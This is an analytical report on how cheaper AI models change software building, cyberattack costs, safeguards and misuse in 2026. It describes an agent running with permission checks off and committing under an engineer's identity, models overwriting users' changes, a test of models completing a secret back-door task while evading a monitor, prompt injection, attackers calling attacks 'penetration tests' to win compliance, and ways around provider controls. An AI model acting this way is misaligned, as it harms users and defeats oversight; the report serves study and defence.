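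Uber says its cost per 1,000 requests, with the model held constant, fell by 34% from its peak, so the same money buys 52% more requests. If requests have grown faster than this since April, cheaper models must account for the rest. Uber sends smaller tasks to less expensive models, and its technology chief also credits experiments with open-weight models. Uber could afford a team to do this work, but a small firm with the same overrun may have to use agents less.

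### Hobbyists who rebuild games

Decompiling a game means recreating its source code from the finished program. Hobbyists do this to move old games to new machines, modify them or search for glitches. In "matching" decompilation, the strictest version, the new code must compile to the same program as the original. A moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years to decompile.

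In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked video game reverse-engineering projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that "functions at a basic level" (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). People were copying unfinished projects, having AI complete them and rushing out barely working games. The administrator could no longer tell which projects were mainly human work.

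This is one person's account, but it is a clear case of wider access, since one person can now do work that used to need a skilled group. The task also suits agents unusually well because an agent can automatically compare its program with the original, so a person doesn't need to check every attempt. Someone designing a new game has no original to compare it with.

### Lower prices or better models

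The decomp.dev administrator attributes the surge to better models, naming GPT-6 Astra. Astra had the highest launch price of any OpenAI flagship in 2026, so falling API prices can't explain the surge. The model probably made the work possible, and flat-rate subscriptions made it affordable for hobbyists.

The timing of the wider increase supports the same conclusion. New apps and GitHub activity accelerated from early 2025, before most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's large price cuts, which came after June 2026. Zhu found that between those dates the average posted price of models on sale rose slightly while their capability improved a great deal. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of coding agents on commits grew in step with major model releases. The effect of autocomplete did not grow in the same way for people who adopted it in mid-2022, when the model behind it stayed much the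 same. Better models therefore seem to explain more of the growth than practice with the tool does.

In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the developers sent 44% more messages to Cursor's agents each week, and 68% more for highly complex work. A price cut alone would not obviously explain the larger increase for complex work, but price and quality changed together, because Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's price.

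A better model at the same price also makes any given result cheaper, so better quality and lower price are partly the same cause. The distinction still matters because, if better models had cost proportionally more, large companies might have bought them anyway, but hobbyists and small firms probably would not have. OpenRouter's summer discounts show that price can affect how much customers use models even when quality stays the same, but they don't show how many people built something for the first time.

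Better models therefore probably explain most of the increase in building until mid-2026. Luna's 80% price cut could provide a cleaner test of the effect of price, because the model stayed the same, but the app counts stop a month before the cut.

### Barriers that price doesn't remove

Someone still has to judge the code that agents write, and the time this takes can cost more than the tokens. A person who can't read the code has to judge it by whether the program appears to work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in users' commits, so agents wrote about 168 lines for every 100 that users kept. In "vibe coding", where the user leaves nearly all the writing to the agent, users kept more of the code, but each line they kept cost more.

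*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a business application that began on Replit, a service on which users describe an app and an agent builds it. In July 2026, the company behind the application moved about 241,000 lines of this code into its own systems. Many defects appeared only with real data and a full load of users. The first version may have been cheap to build, but keeping it running took five developers, who made 1,019 commits and put new versions into production 232 times over four months.

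The study's full title indicates that access held agents back more than reasoning did when they debugged databases. An agent can't diagnose a fault in records it can't see. But giving it access is a security risk, because customer data may leave the company and an agent with broad permissions can do damage before anyone notices. In this case, the agent ran with its permission checks switched off and made commits under the engineer's identity. A large company can set up a restricted copy of its data for agents to work on, but a person building alone may not know they need one.

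Some people can't buy access at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic sell it only in the countries on their published lists, which have long excluded mainland China and Russia. Customers also need a payment method the company accepts. Access can also be interrupted, as when US export controls suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Open-weight models avoid some of these limits, but running one privately requires hardware and technical skill.

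These barriers do less to stop someone who builds software to cause harm, since that person has no customers to protect and may need the program to work only once.

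## Safety tests of cheap models and the cost of safeguards

An attacker who wants an AI model to break into a company's network needs one that can do it and doesn't refuse. Government testers have begun to measure what such a break-in costs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168, with its safeguards against misuse switched off. Some open-weight models cost far less per attempt but usually fail an easier test. The newest small models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse harmful requests about as often as the companies' flagship models, but the small models' low prices leave less money for checking how customers use them.

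### The price of a simulated break-in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than an earlier one and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September, never compromised it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months preparing the range with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to hold for much longer.

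| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The median cost fell by 61% between the two models. OpenAI charges 20% less for input and output on the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 60% less for cache reads. If AISI calculated both costs at list prices, the lower prices could explain a fall of at most 60%, and only if the whole bill came from cache reads. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably used fewer tokens too, which would fit its shorter runs.

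*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends that testers report what amounts to cost per completed task alongside success rates. Ordinary users often have to pay someone to check an agent's work, but an attacker usually knows whether a break-in succeeded. Tokens therefore make up a larger share of an attacker's cost per attempt than of an ordinary user's, and it may be worthwhile for an attacker to keep retrying a model that seldom succeeds.

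GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower. At a 78% success rate, it would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, and each success would cost roughly $215.

The larger uncertainty is how well the model would do against a defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice the intrusion.

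Irregular's tests suggest this would matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success at evasion was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

Test results differ on how well models find flaws that nobody planted. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large code library, and all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. They scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw. AISI, however, saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools to get through a network with no planted route. Both results could be right, because a weakness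 in a network's setup may be easier to find than one in a large library.

A real attacker also has to choose a victim, get a first foothold, turn the access into money and avoid arrest. The $168 covers none of this. But real attacks can be cheaper than tests in one respect. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress in the same system. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders.

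### Cheaper models on an easier range

AISI has published costs for open-weight models on an older range, The Last Ones. The range simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 reached only about step 11 of the attack on average, and V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model released seven months earlier. Repeating low-cost runs will not complete the attack if the model always stalls at the same step.

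In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. A closed model had first completed the range only in April.

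The assessment gives no cost for Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten runs. If each run cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, a success would cost $460 on average. But one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.25% to 45%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from about $100 to more than $18,000.

The savings on shorter tasks are clearer. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' list prices and exclude every task the cheaper model sometimes failed, so they show the open-weight models at their best value.

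Overall, the open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the larger jumps that closed models made from April onward. Kimi K3, for example, achieved the most serious outcome on none of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the best closed models achieved it on 20.

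Small closed models can be weak at cyberattacks as well. Anthropic tested its Claude 5.5 models on multi-stage cyber challenges with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off. Haiku, the smallest, completed 3.3% of the challenges, Sonnet 46.1% and Opus 67.6%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5 and completed about a twentieth as many challenges. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, a completed challenge would cost about half as much with Haiku as with Opus. Haiku's prices are five times as high for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens as for shorter ones, so with those prompts a completed challenge would cost 2.6 times as much as with Opus. Both averages are misleading, because Haiku probably completed only the easiest challenges, and an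 attacker who needed one of the others might never succeed with it, however many times they retried.

### The cost of finding and fixing flaws

Cost figures for defensive work are harder to find. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is close to the cost of a Zero Energy break-in, but each task covered one piece of software, and a company may have hundreds to check.

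The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the models in mid-2026, concludes from OpenAI's tests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI expected that this defensive advantage might narrow. Two months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

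*Beyond Success Rate* compares carrying out attacks with investigating security alerts and finds that a larger reasoning budget helps less with investigations. Their success depends more on using tools carefully and finding the right records. If that holds for newer models, cheaper tokens alone will help attackers more than investigators.

### Small and flagship models on harmful requests

A model can be unsafe because it helps people who intend harm, or because outsiders can make it act against its user. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. The instructions might, for example, tell the agent to forward the user's private messages.

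Anthropic (2026) publishes results for both on its Transparency Hub. The harmful coding test ran 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests to write malware, ten times each.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $1.00 | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
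| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than Opus 5.5, although with 61 distinct requests, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The difference between the two generations of Haiku is much larger. The new model costs a tenth as much per token and is safer on all three tests. (It also splits text into more tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, counted about 25% more for the same long prompt, so the real price cut is somewhat smaller.)

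Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection better than Haiku 5.5, but the gap depends on the kind of work. Attacks on Haiku succeeded 24.4% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 4.0% when it used other tools and 0.2% when it wrote code. By this measure, Haiku adds little risk for a coding agent that never operates a screen.

Haiku's lower ability makes it safer in another respect. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary job along with a secret, harmful one, such as installing a back door, and tested whether they could finish the harmful job without an automated monitor detecting it. When the monitor did not have access to the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

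OpenAI's tests of the three GPT-5.6 models had similar results. On difficult requests from real users, Luna, the smallest model, scored better on safety than Sol in six of eight categories. Most of the differences were under two percentage points, but on gory content Luna gave acceptable answers 58.5% of the time and Sol 70.8%.

Luna was worse at avoiding accidents. In a test of whether models overwrite a user's own changes while working on a task, Luna avoided doing so 73% of the time, compared with 81% for Terra and 83% for Sol. Such accidents can harm a model's own user even when nobody intends it, and a cheap model is more likely to run unsupervised.

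None of these comparisons include all the safeguards that providers add to a model, and cheaper models sometimes get fewer of them. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. It added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through, but the system card lists them only for Sol and Terra. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 cybersecurity safeguards that are lighter than those on its other recent models but stricter than those on Haiku 4.5.

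Lighter safeguards are reasonable for a model that completes 3.3% of the relevant challenges, but they are harder to justify once a small model matches the flagship from a year earlier. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a provider would have to reconsider its safeguards with every release.

Most of the recent improvement has come from better training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one attack in 480 succeeded instead of one in 27. Developers can use similar training on their small models, and Haiku's results suggest that Anthropic has.

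### Open-weight models in US government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. Its parent agency, NIST, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind in performance, cost and security. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models.

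In 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the tasks both always solved. This differs greatly from CAISI's 2025 finding on cost, partly because DeepSeek has become cheaper and partly because CAISI compared it with GPT-5 mini, a small American model, while AISI compared it with a flagship.

Security has also improved in at least one open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known prompt injections tried on the model succeeded. It held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system developed specifically for it, but not as long as the American closed models.

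GLM-5.2 did less to prevent misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to work as an agent and build a working exploit. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its refusal training, so CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily the model can be misused. Resistance to prompt injection is more durable, because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. Better training by open-weight developers will therefore protect their honest users more than it protects people whom other users might try to harm.

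### What automated checks cost

A provider that hosts a model can check every conversation with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Together, they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

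In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a version that needs less computation. A very small classifier called a probe reads internal activity that the model already produces, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported about 1% extra computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

The earlier 50-step coding session costs 6.5 cents on GPT-6 Luna. If the same percentages applied to Luna and OpenAI passed the cost on to customers, the 2025 system would add 1.5 cents to that session and the 2026 system less than a tenth of a cent.

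However, a percentage measured on a large model may not apply to a small one. The session costs $6.50 on Claude Fable 5, so a check that added 1% would cost 6.5 cents. The same check would double the price of the Luna session. Automated checks stay affordable on cheap models only if the checks get cheaper too. Probes get cheaper because a smaller model has less internal activity to read, but the larger classifier behind them costs the same per exchange whichever model the customer uses.

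Some providers also monitor agents for harmful behavior that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI does this whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for a customer, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". It can recover that cost more easily at Astra's prices than it could at Luna's.

### What human review costs

People don't get cheaper when tokens do. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on a session, both of which are assumptions. Each review then costs 50 cents, nearly eight times as much as the Luna session. The share of sessions a provider can review before it doubles the cost of running them is

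share = session cost ÷ review cost

which is 13% for Luna. If the session's price fell by another 80%, the share would fall to 2.6%. For the $6.50 session on Fable 5, reviewing 13% would add only 1% to the cost.

Providers can reduce the number of reviews by sending people only the sessions that a classifier flags. But an agent's session gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share r of ordinary exchanges, and each of the 50 steps counts as a separate exchange, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false flag is

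1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

The table uses Anthropic's two refusal rates for r and assumes that someone spends a minute on every flagged session.

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per exchange | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 17% | 2.5% |
| Average review cost per session | 8.7 cents | 1.2 cents |
| As a share of the Luna session's price | 133% | 19% |
| As a share of the Fable 5 session's price | 1.3% | 0.2% |

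At the 2025 rate, reviews would cost more than the Luna session itself. The real share of flagged sessions is probably lower, because false flags tend to cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects, such as legitimate security work. But one minute is very little time to review a session with about 100,000 words of new text. Spending half an hour on each flagged session would add 37 cents per session even at the 2026 rate, nearly six times Luna's price.

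False flags also take up customers' time. If each one stops the agent and takes five minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, the average cost at the 2026 rate is 25 cents per session. A customer might therefore switch to a provider with fewer checks even if the checks were free. OpenAI accepts some of this disruption. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

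Other safety costs don't grow with the number of sessions. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. Spread over 100 million sessions, this is about a cent each, or a sixth of the Luna session's price. Over a billion sessions, it is about a tenth of a cent each. A small company that hosts open-weight models would have to spread the cost of the same search over far fewer customers, at prices that already leave little margin.

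## Incident records and restrictions on access

Criminals and state-backed hackers now run agents against real organizations, and many of them choose cheap models. In November 2026, the FBI reported that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice among attackers using ARTEX, a free program that turns a language model into a hacking agent. AI-assisted attacks have risen sharply since September, but the timing fits the spread of such programs better than it fits any price cut. During the year, AI companies and the US government also restricted access to several closed models for between two weeks and about two months, which nobody can do to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

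### ARTEX and the FBI's warnings

ARTEX is a harness, like the one that runs Codex, but for breaking into networks. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and several agents look for exposed systems, try ways in and copy data. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator connects it to one, often through an API. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the FBI's alert of November 13. According to the alert, ARTEX's developer published it in July for authorized security testing and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse.

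The withdrawal came too late to stop ARTEX from spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

The November alert describes attacks on banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies since at least August. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because they are capable, cheap and comply when the operator calls the attack a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in).

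Low cost can't be the only reason attackers choose DeepSeek V4 Flash over GPT-6 Luna. The 50-step session costs only about three cents less, which few attackers would care about. They gain more from a model that doesn't refuse their requests and that several companies host.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) extends the warning to other hacking programs and to attacks on law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI.) It lists signs by which victims can recognize an agent. An agent makes decisions quickly, modifies failed requests within moments and immediately tries any password it finds. ARTEX may also leave its name in the traffic or number its files in sequence.

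Ordinary attack scripts are also fast, and attackers can change the names their software sends, so a victim could mistake a script for an agent or miss an agent whose operator was careful. The warning shows that these attacks happen, but it includes no count of incidents, so it does not show how fast they are growing.

Researchers at the security company Wiz have stronger evidence for individual cases. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) explain that ARTEX originally left its control panel open to the internet, often with a default password. Wiz found one operator's logs this way and could compare them with the traces left on the victim's systems. In another campaign, an operator attacked more than a dozen organizations and used over 220 internet addresses against one of them. Blocking by address is almost useless against that many. The agents labeled much of their work "pentest".

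McCarthy and Ramati also report that requests for Wiz's incident response team tripled and that companies disclosed 20 related incidents in about three weeks, compared with nine in the previous wave. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and companies that have read about ARTEX are more likely to look for it. The rise may be real but smaller than these figures suggest.

The FBI's first alert appeared on the day of a nationwide halt to US flights and a day after a large Microsoft outage, but timing alone is poor evidence of a link. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting ARTEX to either event.

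### The UK's "marked rise"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more emphasis on price. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, drawing on incidents at organizations in several sectors. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attacking has become cheaper because hacking programs are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

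The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools could do only what a typical attacker could already do. The agents add speed, persistence and low cost. This is compatible with the FBI's statement that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks, because more people can now use the existing techniques.

"Marked rise" is a judgment that gives no rate of growth, and it covers only detected attacks. The NCSC describes current agents as noisy and easy to detect, so a shift from quiet human attackers to agents would increase detected attacks even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

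### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the best monthly figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *日本個資外洩危機* (Li, 2026) gives the number of those reports that involved unauthorized access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
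| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the real total is higher.

The commission counts leaks regardless of their cause. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers using AI, and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes the use of Chinese AI as possible. The table is therefore a good measure of the rise in breaches, but it doesn't show how much of that rise involved AI.

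Shared suppliers could account for part of the jump. When an attacker breaks into a cloud provider, every affected customer may file its own report, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases are increasing. If one compromised supplier had 200 customers, a single attack could produce a quarter of October's reports. Publicity may also have prompted companies to search their records and find older intrusions. Slow decisions by the victims, which News On Japan's experts also blame, probably do not explain the jump, because Japanese companies presumably decided just as slowly in September.

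### Price, skill or better tools

Low token prices alone can't explain when reports increased. DeepSeek V4 Flash went on sale in April, but Japan received slightly fewer reports in May. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% at the end of July, but reports rose by only 11% in August. The large jump came in October, two or three months after ARTEX began circulating. Open-weight models had also improved by then, and attackers need time to learn a new program, so the data can't distinguish the effect of better models from that of better tools.

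Low prices probably matter most for attacks on many targets at once, because a spy who wants one particular ministry's files can afford even an expensive model. Running one 50-step session against each of 10,000 companies costs about $350 on V4 Flash and $65,000 on Claude Fable 5. If one company in 1,000 has left a password exposed, each success costs about $35 on V4 Flash and $6,500 on Claude Fable 5.

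Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) listed three barriers that had kept criminals away from AI: restricted access, high costs and little reason to change methods that worked. In July, researchers told Axios that all three were weakening. Japan's figures fit that account, in which cost is one of several barriers.

### What providers see on their own systems

A provider can read an attacker's prompts, so it doesn't have to infer AI use from traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognized its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. In another, people linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, with agents doing nearly all of the work, broke into a software supplier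 and took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

These are the cases Anthropic found most notable, so nobody can calculate a trend from them. The same is true of Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyzes 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only its own models and that the most capable attackers may use others to avoid monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, and describes a move from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

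Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months of the period, it was expensive, and attackers had cheaper models that rarely refused. Anthropic could also have missed some cases.

A provider loses revenue, at least at first, when it enforces its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that accounts the company later restricted or closed brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. The filing doesn't identify these customers or break down what they did, so the share is not a measure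 of cybercrime.

### Stolen and resold access

An attacker can also use a closed model through someone else's account. The provider uses an API key, which is a secret string, to identify the account to bill, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Thieves look for these keys automatically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy computers that offered fake cloud credentials to intruders. One operator took 53 of the fake credentials over six days and, within ten seconds of a theft, tried them on the cheapest model in Amazon's AI service, probably to test whether they worked.

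Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal API keys and then used those keys to run the model that searched for more, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. These groups paid nothing for tokens, whatever the list price. Some of this evidence came from decoys, as Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out, so it shows the method but not how many real companies lost keys.

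Illicit resellers sell such access. They collect keys or open accounts under false names, then use them to forward their customers' requests. The provider sees the reseller's account but not the customer using it, so it may check the wrong person's identity. If the provider closes the account, the reseller moves its customers to another.

### Distillation

A customer can also use an API for distillation, by collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model on them. Each request may look ordinary, so the provider has to recognize the pattern across thousands of accounts, and it can't take back answers it has already sold.

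In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy coding agent can exceed in a week. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $400,000 in total, a small sum for a company that trains large models. Cuts in API prices also lower the cost of collecting data this way.

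On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already responded to the charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

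Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller ones, and US law doesn't forbid distillation as such. OpenAI and Anthropic object to others distilling their models because their terms ban customers from using the answers to build a competing model. The disagreement is about consent and whether a breach of contract should be a matter of national security.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. Even at 2,000 tokens each, that is 300 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. A small number of good examples can greatly improve a model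 in the last stages of training, so the comparison doesn't rule out a large effect. But it seems unlikely that so few examples could replace DeepSeek's own work on cheaper model designs.

If distillation were the main cause, blocking it should widen the gap between closed and open-weight models. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, that gap had been narrowing. If it clearly began to widen after the providers tightened enforcement in August and September, that would support the US official's view.

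### The controls a provider can use

Providers of closed models have five main controls, and each has a known way around it.

| Control | What it does | Way around it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Ties use to a person or company | Stolen keys, false names, resellers | Lost privacy, delay, exclusion |
| Spending and rate limits | Caps the damage from one account | Many accounts | Interrupted work |
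| Monitoring | Finds misuse and leads to bans | Splitting a task across accounts | Stored prompts, false alarms |
| Routing to a weaker model | Withholds the best help on risky subjects | Disguising the request | Worse answers on legitimate work |
| Trusted-user programs | Gives fuller access to approved users | Theft of an approved account | Exclusion of small or unknown users |

Spending limits become much less effective against attackers as prices fall. A $100 cap allows about 32 of the 50-step sessions on Fable 5.2, but more than 1,500 on GPT-6 Luna. To limit attackers to about 32 sessions on Luna, OpenAI would have to cap users at about $2, which an honest small firm could spend in an afternoon. Limits still help the owner of a stolen key, who may otherwise discover the theft from the bill.

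Account checks and monitoring work better together than alone. If a provider only monitors use, a banned user can come back under a new name, a risk that Anthropic warns investors about in its filing. Account checks alone wouldn't have caught the stolen key, because the account's real owner had passed them. But a provider that does both knows who the customer is and what the customer wrote, which many businesses and journalists have good reason to dislike.

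Routing flagged requests to a weaker model is less restrictive than a ban. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safeguards did this with some requests on sensitive subjects, so wrongly flagged users still got an answer. The switch is a small inconvenience in a single conversation, but in an agent's task the weaker model may make a mistake at step 20 that the stronger model then builds on for 30 more steps.

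### Who lost access in 2026

Anthropic ran the strictest trusted-user program, Project Glasswing. In April, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them.

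Fable 5 was also suspended under US export controls shortly after its launch, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request.

| Model | Who went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone outside the selected organizations | About two months, until Fable 5, a model of the same class |
| Claude Fable 5 | Users including customers of Vercel's gateway | Almost three weeks, until July 1 |
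| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside the preview | 13 days, from June 26 to July 9 |

The restrictions affected people differently. A small company that had built a product on Fable 5 in its first days would have had to replace the model at once, while a prospective customer of GPT-5.6 only had to wait. Glasswing favored organizations that Anthropic already considered important, although a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the same help.

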